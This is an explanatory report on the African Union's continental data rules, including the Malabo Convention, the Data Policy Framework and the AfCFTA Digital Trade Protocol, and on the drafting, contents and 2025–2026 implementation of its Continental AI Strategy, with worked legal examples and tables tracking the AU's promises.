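# The African Union's Continental AI Strategy and Continental Data Governance

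## The African Union's powers and its data rules, 2014–2024

The African Union (AU) is an organisation of 55 African states based in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. Since 2014 it has produced a series of texts on digital technology: a treaty on cyber security and personal data, a digital strategy, a policy framework for data, a trade protocol with rules on data flows and, in July 2024, a Continental AI Strategy. The older texts matter to the AI strategy because they cover who may collect Africans' data, where it may go and who checks. Only the cyber security treaty and the trade protocol can bind a government, and according to the latest public records, most governments have joined neither.

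### Who decides, and what binds

The Assembly, made up of heads of state and government, is the AU's highest organ and adopts its treaties. The Executive Council, made up of foreign ministers, prepares the Assembly's decisions and approves many policies itself. Committees of the ministers responsible for a subject, such as communications or justice, vet drafts before they reach either body. The AU Commission, the secretariat, writes most of the drafts and coordinates their implementation, and AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, runs programmes and advises governments. Much of the coordination goes through the regional economic communities, such as ECOWAS in West Africa, the East African Community and SADC in southern Africa. Officially, all of them work towards Agenda 2063, the AU's long-term development plan.

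In practice, none of these bodies makes law that applies directly inside member states, as a European Union regulation does once it takes effect. An AU treaty binds a state once that state has ratified or acceded to it and the treaty has entered into force. Signing alone commits a government to very little. A bound state must still write the treaty's rules into its own law, a step known as domestication, and companies and citizens usually encounter the rules only in that national form.

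Strategies, frameworks, guidelines and resolutions are political commitments, and a government that ignores one breaks no law. The Continental AI Strategy is one such commitment. The Executive Council endorsed it in Accra in July 2024, according to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) page, and no state has to ratify it.

### The Malabo Convention

The AU's main data treaty is the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, which the Assembly adopted in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in June 2014. Chapter I covers electronic transactions, from online advertising to electronic signatures. Chapter II covers personal data. Chapter III covers national cyber security policy and lists computer crimes that states must write into their criminal law. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) described the treaty as the only cyber security convention in the world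 to combine these subjects.

Chapter II is the most relevant part for AI. Article 11 of the text the African Union (2014) adopted requires each State Party to set up an independent authority to protect personal data. Government ministers, business executives and shareholders in technology companies may not sit on it, its members take no instructions, and the state must give it money and staff. Under Article 12, the authority can audit, hear complaints, issue warnings, withdraw permissions, impose fines and, in an emergency, halt processing. Organisations that process personal data must normally file a declaration with the authority, but they need its permission first for genetic data, health research and biometric data (Article 10(4)).

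Article 14(5) is the closest the Convention comes to a rule on AI, although it was written well before current systems existed. It protects people from decisions based "solely on automated processing" meant to evaluate personal aspects of them, if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them substantially. The article applies if software scores a loan applicant and rejects her without human involvement. It probably does not apply if a loan officer reads the score and then decides, and the Convention has no test for how much the officer must do. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation permits solely automated decisions with consent, for a contract or under a specific law, but the Convention lists no such exceptions. It also does not give the applicant a right to an explanation or to a human review.

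Under Article 14(6), a data controller (whoever decides to collect the data and for what purpose) may not send data to a state outside the AU unless that state ensures an adequate level of protection for privacy and fundamental rights. This ban does not apply if the controller first requests authorisation from the national authority. Presumably the authority must also grant the request, since Article 12 gives it the power to authorise such transfers. The Convention gives no further criteria for adequacy, and no AU body keeps a list of adequate countries under it.

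Article 1 defines a "Member State" of the AU separately from a "State Party" that has ratified the Convention, and Article 14(6) uses the term "Member State". The export rule therefore never applies between two AU member states, even if one of them has no data protection law.

Enforcement between governments is weak. Article 34 leaves disputes to negotiation, mediation and similar means, and does not require states to submit to a court.

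### Nine years to enter into force

Article 36 required fifteen ratifications for the Convention to enter into force. Senegal deposited the first in August 2016, and Mauritius deposited the second only in March 2018. The African Union's (2024) status list, dated 8 July 2024, shows ten deposits by March 2021 and the fifteenth, from Mauritania, on 9 May 2023. The Convention entered into force thirty days later, on 8 June 2023.

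The convention's breadth probably explains much of the delay. A government that wanted the data chapter also had to accept rules on electronic commerce and cybercrime, including a duty to criminalise online insults aimed at people because of their race, religion or political opinion (Article 29). A timeline in Diplo's *The Malabo Convention* (2024) lists an online petition against the draft in 2013. Many states also had little existing law to build on. The Council of Europe found that by mid-2016 only 12 of 54 African countries had basic legal provisions on cybercrime and electronic evidence.

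The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states, also had a treaty, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which is open to countries outside Europe. By August 2016 Mauritius had joined it, South Africa had signed it, and Ghana, Morocco and Senegal had been invited to join. African states have continued to join since. Benin, Cameroon, Sierra Leone and Tunisia had signed Malabo but not ratified it by July 2024. All four acceded to Budapest between December 2023 and June 2024, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). These accessions are weak evidence about the nine years before Malabo came into force, because they happened afterwards and because Côte d'Ivoire, Rwanda and São Tomé and Príncipe have joined both treaties. Budapest covers cybercrime, so a state that joins only Budapest takes on no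 duty to create a data protection authority.

The Malabo Convention had 16 parties on the July 2024 list, the latest being São Tomé and Príncipe. Another 13 states, including Nigeria and South Africa, had signed but not ratified it. These figures exclude any later ratifications. Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Algeria, Morocco, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo had neither signed nor ratified. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa have their own data protection statutes, but the continent's largest economies have no obligations to one another under the Convention.

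The AU could update the Convention for AI by amending it. Diplo's timeline marks 2023 with the single word "Revisionists" but gives no names or proposal. Under Article 37, any State Party may propose an amendment, and the Assembly may adopt it on the Executive Council's recommendation. Like the Convention itself, the amendment would then need fifteen ratifications to enter into force. The Convention took nine years to reach that number, so a quick revision seems unlikely.

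### Targets and guidance: the 2020 strategy and the 2022 framework

While the Malabo Convention still lacked ratifications, the AU turned to texts that did not require ratification. The main goal of the Digital Transformation Strategy for Africa (2020–2030) is a secure digital single market by 2030. Its other targets for that year include a connection of at least 6 megabits per second for everyone at no more than one US cent per megabyte, and a digital legal identity for 99.9 per cent of people.

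Africa is far from universal internet access. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, estimated that fewer than four in ten people on the continent used the internet in 2024. The best measure of progress toward the single market is the Digital Trade Protocol, the treaty meant to create the market's rules. With four years left, the protocol has no recorded date of entry into force.

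The AU summit endorsed the Data Policy Framework in February 2022. The framework covers non-personal as well as personal data. It starts from the economic argument that data becomes more valuable as more people can share, combine and reuse it, because many people can use the same data at once without using it up. On this view, a government that only guards data, or a continent that splits it among 55 national systems, loses most of the benefit. The stated aim is to create a shared African data space by harmonising national rules.

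The Framework therefore recommends that states pass data protection laws, fund independent authorities, adopt open standards and make suitable data available to African researchers and firms. It also recommends that the AU develop a mechanism for cross-border data flows and convene a regular continental forum on data. These recommendations are not binding, but some have since been written into a treaty. Article 22 of the Digital Trade Protocol's annex on data transfers contains duties on open data standards, shared data infrastructure and a continental forum that closely follow the Framework.

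In April 2025, the chairperson of the AU Commission, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, spoke at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali. According to the AU's statement on his speech, which the EU-Africa Chamber republished as *African Union Champions Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa's Socioeconomic Transformation*, 22 of the 35 interested countries were receiving AU-led technical support on the Framework. The other twenty AU members had apparently not expressed interest. These figures don't show how many countries had finished a national data policy or passed a law.

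### The Digital Trade Protocol

The African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA) is an agreement, in force since May 2019, to remove trade barriers across the continent. The Assembly added a protocol on digital trade on 18 February 2024. The Protocol treats restrictions on data mainly as obstacles to commerce, whereas the Malabo Convention treats data as a matter of individual rights, so the two set different defaults.

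Article 20 of the African Union's *AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade* requires State Parties to allow data, including personal data, to cross borders for digital trade. A state may restrict transfers for a legitimate public policy objective or an essential security interest, but the restriction must not discriminate arbitrarily, serve as a disguised trade barrier or go further than necessary.

Article 22 restricts data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process data inside a country. A state may not require a business from another State Party to use or locate servers on its territory as a condition of trading there. The same exceptions apply as for transfers. How much localisation these exceptions allow has become an active question since the AU's Peace and Security Council called for data localisation in 2026. Article 22 also commits states to encourage the use of computing facilities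 within the State Parties, so the Protocol favours African hosting but forbids most ways of requiring it.

Article 24 bars a state from demanding the source code of foreign-owned software, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of allowing the software to be sold or used. Regulators and courts can still require the code or algorithm for a specific investigation, audit or court case, or for public interest reasons that the Protocol left to an annex.

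The Protocol itself contains little on emerging technologies. Under Article 34, states agree to facilitate their adoption and regulation, and to develop frameworks for ethical and safe use "as appropriate".

The Assembly adopted eight annexes in February 2025, and under Article 46 they form part of the Protocol. Three of them, in the AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Annexes* (2025), bear on AI:

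- **Data transfers.** States must hold their data protection laws to a common set of principles. They may restrict transfers to a State Party that lacks such a law (Article 25), and they may restrict transfers of sensitive data, which includes health data (Article 26). Each must designate an authority to enforce the rules, but the annex asks only that it be impartial, where Malabo demands independence.
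- **Source code.** Grounds for access include public safety, health, the prevention of fraud and the prevention of arbitrary discrimination. The regulator must keep the code secure, decide within three months and allow an appeal.
- **Emerging technologies.** The annex names artificial intelligence and machine learning. A state may not shut a business from another State Party out of digital trade solely because it uses such technology. Technical rules must take account of risk and be proportionate, and states should try to set up regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test products under supervision.

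*Digital trade protocol for Africa*, published in The Conversation, argues that the Protocol's default of free data flow could leave Africans' personal data under the control of large foreign technology companies, and that its source-code rule could hamper the regulation of AI. The annexes address the second concern better than the first. A regulator who suspects that a hiring system discriminates now has an explicit ground for asking to see the code. The annex also defines source code as instructions written by a programmer. An AI model's learned parameters don't fit that definition, so a demand to inspect them arguably falls outside the ban. The exceptions on data flows are wide, but a government that uses them has to be ready to defend its measure as necessary, which may deter small regulators.

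The Protocol has not yet taken effect. It will do so thirty days after the twenty-second ratification, and states will then have five years to align their laws (Article 48). Chitongo (2026) reported in *AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol* that on 5 December 2026 the AU's treaty register showed neither a date of entry into force nor a list of ratifications. In September, according to Africa Intelligence's *AfCFTA steps up efforts to secure support for its second phase* (2026), the trade area's key protocols were still waiting for their first ratifications, and its officials were looking to Ghana and Kenya for help. The first demand in the AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Forum Closes in Lagos with Eight Calls to Action* (2026) was faster ratification.

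The main AfCFTA agreement, by contrast, had 49 ratifications by January 2026, according to Creamer Media's *AfCFTA shifts from treaty architecture to operational trade system amid persistent frictions* (2026). African governments do ratify trade treaties, but they have been slower to ratify those that reach into domestic regulation.

### A worked example

Suppose a health start-up in Ghana collects patient records, stores them with a hosting company in Rwanda, and trains a diagnostic model on a cloud service in the United States. Ghana and Rwanda are both parties to the Malabo Convention. The rules below come from the convention, but in practice they would apply to the start-up through national law, which may be stricter or may not yet meet the convention's requirements.

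Article 14(1) generally prohibits processing health data, so to collect it in Ghana the start-up needs one of the exceptions in Article 14(2), most obviously the patient's written consent. Training a diagnostic model looks like health research, which also requires advance permission from the Ghanaian authority under Article 10(4). Consent to treatment may not cover model training, because Article 13 forbids further use that is incompatible with the original purpose. The start-up must also tell patients about any planned transfer to a third country (Article 16).

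If the start-up stores the data in Rwanda, the export condition in Article 14(6) does not apply, because Rwanda is an AU member. The start-up must choose a host that offers sufficient guarantees of security (Article 13). Storage counts as processing, and Article 9 covers all processing on a State Party's territory, so Rwanda has its own duty to supervise the storage.

If the training takes place in the United States, Article 14(6) applies. The start-up must either establish that the United States ensures adequate protection, with no AU list to consult, or ask the authority for authorisation. Routing the data through Rwanda does not avoid the rule, because the start-up remains the controller throughout. The rule would not apply if the start-up removed everything that identifies a patient, since the records would no longer be personal data, but detailed medical records are hard to anonymise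 reliably.

Article 14(5) bars a clinic from letting an AI system decide by itself who receives treatment. The article does not apply if a doctor actually weighs the system's output when making the decision.

If the start-up stored the records in Kenya instead of Rwanda, the transfer from Ghana would be just as free, because Kenya is also an AU member. But Kenya had neither signed nor ratified the Malabo Convention, according to the 2024 list, so it would have no treaty duty to Ghana to maintain an independent authority or meet a minimum standard. The patient would depend on Kenya's own statute and on the start-up's obligations in Ghana. Protection would be weakest if the start-up passed the records to a Kenyan company that used them for its own purposes. That company would become a controller itself, and only Kenyan law would apply when it sent the records to the United States.

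The Digital Trade Protocol would close some of this gap if it were in force and both states had ratified it. Ghana could restrict transfers of health records, but would have to allow a transfer that digital trade required if a safeguard was in place, such as comparable protection in Kenya or the patient's consent. On a literal reading, one safeguard is enough, because the list in Article 26 of the annex ends in "or". The Kenyan recipient could not pass the records to a third party, including an American cloud company, without the patient's consent or the authority's approval.

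If Kenya had not ratified the Protocol, neither the duty to let the data in nor the limit on passing it on would apply between the two countries. The Protocol would not cover the records at all if the start-up were processing them for Ghana's health ministry, because Article 3 excludes information held or processed for a state.

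## How the Continental AI Strategy was made and what it says, 2019–2024

The Continental AI Strategy is about sixty pages of recommendations on how African governments should use AI, build the capacity to develop it and limit its harms. Its endorsement came in July 2024, almost five years after the first formal request, but the AU Commission only received its mandate to write the strategy in early 2024. The strategy is most detailed on spreading the use of AI. Its safety provisions mainly concern cyber security and misuse, and it has no budget.

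### The working group and the 2021 report

Egypt brought the idea of a common African approach to AI to the AU's communications ministers. At their meeting in Sharm El Sheikh in October 2019, Egypt's minister, Amr Talaat, called for an African expert group on AI, according to the African Union's report of the session. In the African Union's *2019 Sharm El Sheikh Declaration*, the ministers asked member states to set up a working group to study a common African stance on AI, a framework for building capacity across the continent, and a think tank that would recommend joint projects. DataGuidance's *African Bodies* reported that the group first met in Cairo on 3–4 December 2019 and discussed writing an African AI strategy.

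In 2021, AUDA-NEPAD and the African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET), a group of experts that advises the AU, published the next major text, *AI for Africa*. The report discussed the fear that AI would destroy jobs and explored where its use could create new ones, including in farming, health care, finance, transport, water management and mining. It is easy to confuse with the *AI for Africa Blueprint* from Smart Africa, a separate alliance.

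### AUDA-NEPAD's white paper and roadmap

AUDA-NEPAD and the panel then wrote a white paper with support from IDRC, Canada's development research agency. The version posted in April 2024 is dated June 2023. Confusingly, AUDA-NEPAD (2024) called this paper a "Continental Strategy" too. According to IDRC's *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence*, the white paper was also meant as a template for countries that needed help with their own policies. CIPESA (2024), an African digital policy organisation, described regulation on the continent as disparate and reported hopes that the white paper would make it more coherent.

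AUDA-NEPAD's white paper proposed an African Union AI Fund of about US$100 million over five years, whereas the Commission's strategy gives no sum. Start-ups would get 70 per cent of the fund, and the rest would pay for research in start-ups and universities. The full amount comes to roughly $360,000 a year for each member state, which could have supported some young companies but not much computing infrastructure. The paper also proposed an African AI research institute working across several countries.

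AUDA-NEPAD staff also contributed to the Commission's strategy. The final text cites the 2021 report but not the white paper. It recommends a regional fund for responsible AI but does not specify its size.

After the endorsement, the February 2025 version of AUDA-NEPAD's *AI Roadmap for Africa* described itself as a "complementary resource" that turns the Commission's policy into practical steps. But the roadmap only loosely matches the strategy. Its first phase runs from 2025 to 2027, a year longer than the strategy's, and its advisory council and monitoring dashboard overlap with an advisory board and a dashboard in the strategy. Because the Executive Council endorsed the Commission's text, a government looking for the AU's official position should start with that text and treat the roadmap as advice on carrying it out.

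### From framework to endorsement, November 2023 to July 2024

In November 2023 the communications ministers approved a Conceptual Framework on AI, which set out the main elements of a strategy. The Executive Council endorsed the framework at its next session and told the Commission to speed up work on the full text. A working group of member states and pan-African organisations guided the work. According to the African Union's page *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy* (2024), the Commission set up this group. It is unclear how the group relates to the one that met in Cairo.

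The Commission held online consultations, open to anyone, from 19 to 24 April 2024. They covered the opportunities of AI, its risks, the capabilities Africa needs, and cooperation. Each theme had a half-hour panel and an hour of discussion. Written comments were due by 25 April, and a full draft followed in May. This gave people little time to comment on a policy meant to guide 55 states, especially if they had a poor internet connection.

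UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, gave the drafters technical and financial support, according to the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). This may help explain why the text refers so often to UNESCO's tools, such as its method for assessing the ethical impact of AI systems and its handbook for journalism teachers.

The communications ministers unanimously endorsed the strategy at an online session on 11–13 June, together with the African Digital Compact, a broader statement on digital policy. The Executive Council then endorsed the strategy in Accra on 18–19 July.

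### What changed after the May draft

Some changes corrected errors in the draft, which referred to sixteen policy recommendations but then listed fourteen action areas, and scheduled a mid-term review for "2007". The final version has fifteen action areas, because information integrity and media literacy became a separate area, and it schedules the review for 2027.

Other edits changed who would do the work. The African Union's draft proposed an AI observatory to do research and give governments technical help. The final text gives nearly the same tasks to an advisory board. The draft also proposed an African Alliance on AI, a political bloc to lead Africa's part in global negotiations. The final version gives that role to the AU Commission, which would coordinate member states, regional communities and AU organs. This keeps the work inside an existing institution but gives the Commission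 many responsibilities at once.

The May draft recommended effective regulation of AI-based surveillance technologies, particularly those that hinder groups defending other people's rights. The final strategy still names illegal surveillance as a threat, but it drops this recommendation and adds one on child online safety to the same list. The executive summary also no longer includes "ethnic minorities" among its examples of people at risk of discrimination. Political discomfort is a plausible explanation, since governments buy and use surveillance systems and had to approve the strategy, but the two texts alone cannot prove it.

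The draft also put the cost of regional programmes at "ZZZ million", an obvious placeholder, and referred to an appendix with targets, performance indicators, a schedule and costs. The final text omits both and instead calls for the Commission to write a five-year implementation plan.

### The case for AI, and the principles

The strategy starts from the view that AI could speed up African development but that the continent lacks the means to build it. Africa had only 1.8 per cent of the world's large data centres in 2023, according to figures the African Union cites, and most African universities lack powerful computers.

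The economic forecasts are less reliable. The Continental AI Strategy cites an estimate that AI could be worth up to $1.5 trillion to Africa, and equates that sum with 6 per cent of African GDP. Elsewhere it puts the combined GDP of AU members at about $3.4 trillion, which would make $1.5 trillion about 44 per cent. Another estimate, of $110–220 billion a year from generative AI, was calculated by assuming that Africa would receive 5 per cent of a worldwide gain forecast by the consultancy McKinsey. The strategy acknowledges that evidence on AI's impact in Africa is lacking.

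Eight principles guide the strategy:

- Local First
- People-centred
- Human Rights and Human Dignity
- Peace and Prosperity
- Inclusion and Diversity
- Ethics and Transparency
- Cooperation and Integration
- Skills Development, Public Awareness and Education

"Local First" is the strategy's most distinctive principle. It means that AI in Africa should above all address African problems, such as health care, food security and water, with African solutions, and that local talent should grow in the process. The principle would still allow a health ministry to buy an American model, and the strategy encourages governments to work with private companies to get access to advanced AI.

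The strategy's funding plans show the same tension. Under the strategy, AI development should depend primarily on African governments and companies, so that the continent has "sovereign AI capabilities". Yet the African Union describes financing from the African private sector as insignificant and plans to seek funds from foreign governments, companies and philanthropists. "Local First" will therefore probably depend on foreign money for at least the next few years.

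### Focus areas and action areas

The strategy's executive summary lists five focus areas: benefits, risks, capabilities, cooperation and investment. The body adds a sixth, governance, which the summary treats as part of addressing risks. The difference has no practical effect. The fifteen action areas contain the programme itself and are easier to remember in four groups.

| Group | Action areas, with their numbers in the strategy |
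|---|---|
| Rules and protection | Governance and regulation (1), ethical principles (10), technical standards for safety and security (11) |
| Putting AI to use | Public services (2), priority sectors (3), private companies (4), start-ups (5) |
| Building capability | Data and computing (6), information integrity and media literacy (7), skills (8), research and innovation (9) |
| Money and cooperation | Investment (12), cooperation within Africa (13), a role in global AI governance (14), partnerships with other regions (15) |

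Agriculture, health and education are the top three sectors for adoption, and climate adaptation also has its own chapter. The advice for each is similar and includes sharing examples of what works, raising awareness, and designating a centre of excellence to collect evidence. Some recommendations are more specific, such as early warning systems for floods and droughts, or tools for infectious diseases and maternal health.

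### How governments should regulate

The governance chapter has five parts. Governments would begin with the laws they already have, including those on data protection, consumer rights, competition, intellectual property and access to information. The African Union calls enacting and fully implementing these laws "a crucial first step". Governments would then look for gaps in areas such as protection for gig workers, standards for public purchases of AI, and approval of AI as a medical device.

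The third part is national AI strategies, which governments should write after open public consultation. The fourth is assessment through independent reviews and impact studies that measure how a system affects people, preferably with those people taking part. The last is ongoing African-led research into new risks and whether the rules work.

Suppose a welfare ministry wants software to decide who receives cash payments. It would first check what data protection law allows. It might find that its purchasing rules do not require the seller to test for bias. The national strategy could specify which authority supervises such systems. An impact assessment would take place before the launch, and researchers would later check whether the software had wrongly cut off eligible families.

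This order makes sense for states with few regulators because they do not have to wait for a dedicated AI law, but it assumes that the older laws work. A data protection statute does little to protect the welfare applicant if the authority that enforces it has no staff. Governments need not follow the order strictly. Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal already had stand-alone AI strategies by July 2024.

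The chapter also proposes public registers that would list the AI systems in use in member states, the people they may affect, any incidents, and how to complain. Independent national institutions would oversee the use of AI, enforce standards and provide remedies. States would set standards for buying AI, and the AU would help develop model laws for them to adapt. Bounty contests would reward citizens who find bias or other serious faults in AI systems.

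The registers could be especially useful, since people cannot contest a decision by a system they have never heard of. But the proposal doesn't specify whether the registers should include private systems or who would keep them. It would cover every bank's fraud filter and every phone's keyboard if read literally. A government would probably have to start with public agencies.

The strategy also favours "risk-based" regulation, in which stricter rules apply to more dangerous uses, and mentions the EU's AI Act as one model to consider. The Act sorts AI systems into risk categories and bans some practices, but the strategy does neither, so each government must decide what counts as high risk.

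### What "safety" means in the strategy

The safety chapter opens with a definition from cyber security. AI systems are safe and secure if unauthorised people cannot get into them, no data leaks, and operators quickly find and contain any breach.

Drawing on a British government paper about generative AI, the African Union then lists broader threats: cyber-attacks, fraud, impersonation, child sexual abuse images, violence against women through technology, and illegal surveillance. It adds fake media that erode trust in elections and government, and physical danger as AI enters critical infrastructure and military systems. The chapter also describes a feedback loop in which a military AI system wrongly predicts a conflict, one state raises its readiness, its rival does the same, and a real crisis results.

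Nearly all of these are cases of people misusing AI, attackers breaking into it, or ordinary error. AI researchers also use "safety" for the problem of making sure that a capable system pursues the goals its developers intend and stays under human control, which is often called alignment. The chapter does not discuss this problem. The drafters could have known about it, because Lesotho's minister, Nthati Moorosi, who chaired the ministers' committee, raised the "artificial intelligence alignment problem" at the June session. She wanted the global community to consider Africa's needs when addressing it, according to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024). The strategy uses "AI alignment" only to mean how AI fits the goals of Agenda 2063.

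There is a good argument for the AU's emphasis on fraud, disinformation and surveillance. African governments can act on these harms now, and few of them can influence how foreign companies train their models. But countries that import AI systems also import their faults, and the strategy does not specify what tests an advanced model should pass before a power company uses it to help run the grid.

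The Continental AI Strategy recommends that states validate AI systems before schools use them. The African Union's draft also listed what to check, including accuracy, bias, security, explainability and the effect on human agency, but the final version omits this list.

The strategy's most ambitious safety proposal, in the governance chapter, is a regional, independent AI Ethics Board to review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" that could significantly affect African societies. This resembles a licence for building advanced AI, which few governments had considered in 2024. However, the strategy sets no threshold for "large-scale", such as an amount of computing power, and leaves open whether a rejected group would have to stop. The AU could not make the board's decisions binding without a treaty or national laws. Even then, the board would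 rarely review the most powerful models, because companies build them in the United States and China and would have no obvious reason to apply.

A centre of excellence on AI safety and security would analyse risks to digital systems, political institutions and critical infrastructure. An annual conference would bring together member states, international organisations and companies, and an expert group would study the effects of AI on peace and security. The executive summary's list of tasks for the Commission includes the conference and the expert group but not the Ethics Board or the safety centre, which suggests that the latter two have lower priority.

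The strategy refers once to existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The Commission is to "coordinate and lead" Africa's part in global debates on AI governance and on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The strategy does not define these risks or assess how likely they are. The mandate is still useful because an AU official who speaks on extreme risks at an international summit can cite a text that the continent's foreign ministers endorsed.

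### The timetable and what is missing

The strategy covers 2025 to 2030, after preparation in 2024. Phase I, in 2025 and 2026, is for governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and training. The AU should also create the advisory board and designate centres of excellence in this phase. The AU reserves 2027 for a review and assigns no projects to that year, although summaries often give it as the start of Phase II. Phase II, for the core projects, begins in 2028, so most of the large-scale work falls in the last three years.

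The strategy has no budget or cost estimate. It includes plans for a financing strategy, the regional fund and two forums on paying for responsible AI between 2025 and 2030.

The strategy also has no numerical targets for results. By 2030 member states should have "robust" governance and "high-quality" datasets, and they should "accelerate" adoption, but it does not specify how many countries should have an AI law, how many people should be trained or how much computing power Africa should have. Almost any progress could count as success until the AU chooses the indicators for its planned readiness index, which will include a public dashboard.

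The strategy is not binding and, as is normal for such policies, has no sanctions for governments that do nothing. A more avoidable weakness is that most of the listed actions have no assigned body and no deadline of their own. For example, "Establish a regional independent AI Ethics Board" could be a job for the Commission, AUDA-NEPAD or the member states acting together.

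## Carrying out the strategy, 2025–2026

By the end of Phase I of the Continental AI Strategy in December 2026, heads of state were discussing AI at AU summits, and more than a dozen countries had some kind of national AI policy. The AU's own institutions had moved more slowly. There was no public record of most of the bodies and tools that the strategy promised, and no publicly confirmed money for either of the two continental AI funds under discussion.

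### Phase I, promise by promise

| Promise | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Five-year implementation plan | The AU refers to one, but no text appears to be public |
| AI advisory board | No public trace; a narrower group advises on governance, peace and security |
| AI Ethics Board | No public trace |
| Annual conference on AI safety and security | No public trace; the AU has co-hosted a general AI event |
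| AI readiness index | Still planned in May 2026 |
| Monitoring portal | No public trace |
| Financing strategy | No public trace |

The Commission may be working on some of these without having announced it. The strategy scheduled the advisory board for 2025–2026, whereas work on the Ethics Board only had to begin in that period.

The implementation plan is the most puzzling case. In May 2024, KICTANet's *Validation of the AU, AI continental strategy* (2024), an invitation to review the draft strategy, said the plan would be filled in before the ministers met in June. Later that year the African Union described the strategy as "complemented by a five-year Implementation Plan", although the strategy itself still called for the Commission to write one. In the 2025 statement that the EU-Africa Chamber republished, the AU claimed to be supporting member states through the plan. An internal document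 probably exists, but outsiders have not seen it and so cannot hold anyone to the responsibilities and deadlines it was supposed to set.

The AU has an AI Advisory Group on Governance, Peace and Security, whose chairperson, Samson Itodo, briefed the Peace and Security Council in April 2026. The group has a narrower remit than the planned board, which was meant to help governments with AI policy in general. At the same meeting, the Council told the Commission to "explore" setting up an African centre of excellence on AI, according to the Council's *Communiqué* (2026). The strategy had scheduled its centres of excellence for Phase I, which had only eight months left.

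The event closest to the safety conference was a policy dialogue that Ethiopia organised with the AU Commission in Addis Ababa in May 2025. Its theme was prosperity and collaboration rather than safety. The African Union (2025) reported participants from more than 40 African countries.

The OECD's AI policy database entry on the African Union strategy, updated in May 2026, still listed the readiness index as planned. Qhala, a Kenyan technology company, is developing a separate index of AI talent, according to ITWeb Africa's *Smart Africa unveils the Africa AI Council*. That index is meant for a council outside the AU and covers only one of the subjects the AU's index should measure. The delay matters because the AU plans to review the whole strategy in 2027, and without an index or a portal, the reviewers will have little to compare.

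### The Kigali summit and its declaration

The best-known continental promises on AI since 2024 came from outside the AU's procedures. Rwanda's government hosted the first Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali in early April 2025, with almost 2,000 delegates, according to Brookings' *AI is not Africa's savior*. Ministers and officials signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at the summit. Qhala, Smart Africa and Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution facilitated the text, and the Gates Foundation supported the launch, according to The Star's *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (2025).

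AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 54 signatories: 52 states, the AU and Smart Africa. The only AU members not listed are the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic.

The signatories promised to put AI into school and university curricula, strengthen PhD programmes, and create a framework for African open datasets and open AI models. They also promised regional data centres with high-performance computers, connected by a continental network, and affordable access for universities and start-ups. Governments would take an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI, but the declaration does not define the term. It could mean favouring African-owned companies, or favouring any service that runs on servers in Africa, including those offered by foreign cloud companies. The signatories also endorsed an African AI Scientific Panel to study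 risks and opportunities.

The declaration is not an AU instrument and did not come from the Assembly or the Executive Council. It has no provisions for ratification, reporting or settling disputes, and its commitments have no deadlines. The AU's signature gives it some political weight, and the declaration supports national policies that align with the Continental AI Strategy.

### The Africa AI Council

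The declaration endorsed an Africa AI Council led by Smart Africa's steering committee, which the AU Commission and the International Telecommunication Union co-chair. In early 2025 the organisers planned to present the council's 15 members at the Kigali summit, according to Capital Business's *Africa AI Council launched to boost continental competitiveness* (2025), but Smart Africa did not name them until November.

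Seven members of the Africa AI Council are ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight include regional executives from Google and Microsoft, the Gates Foundation's Africa director, the head of the telecoms company Orange in the Middle East and Africa, and Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria. The AU Commission helped choose them from more than 400 applicants, as allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025) reported. The Council makes recommendations but has no power over governments.

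The Africa AI Council is at least active. Wolfenden's *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (2026) reported on that meeting in March. The Council now has six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance (DIAL) launched an AI Leaders Collective, in which policymakers, researchers and companies will work on one question at a time for these groups. Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) noted that the organisers had not given dates for the first rounds of work or explained how they would select participants.

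### Two funds with similar names

The Kigali declaration's largest promise was a US$60 billion Africa AI Fund, which would draw on public, private and philanthropic money. News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (January 2026) described the fund as still largely on paper, with no funding formula and no public timetable. The article wrongly counts the Democratic Republic of Congo among the signatories, and it calls the Council's structure unclear although Smart Africa had published the members' names two months earlier. But its account of the fund matches the declaration, which names no contributor and no manager. There has been no public sign of a contribution since.

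The fund's proposed size was always hard to believe. It was about 300 times the AI-related funding that African start-ups had raised in two years, which News Ghana put at a little over $200 million. More than 20 African countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, leaving their governments little to contribute. But a Moroccan official pointed out in May 2025 that the fund at least had a cost estimate.

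In April 2026 the Peace and Security Council asked the AU Commission to "expedite the establishment of an African Fund for AI". The word "expedite" suggests that work had already begun, perhaps on the regional fund for responsible AI that the strategy recommends. But the communiqué does not connect the new fund to that recommendation or to the one from Kigali.

| | Africa AI Fund | African Fund for AI |
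|---|---|---|
| Origin | Kigali declaration, April 2025 | Peace and Security Council request, April 2026 |
| Who should set it up | Not specified | AU Commission |
| Size | $60 billion | Not specified |
| Purpose | Infrastructure, companies, skills and research | Infrastructure and start-ups, with targeted support for youth-led companies |
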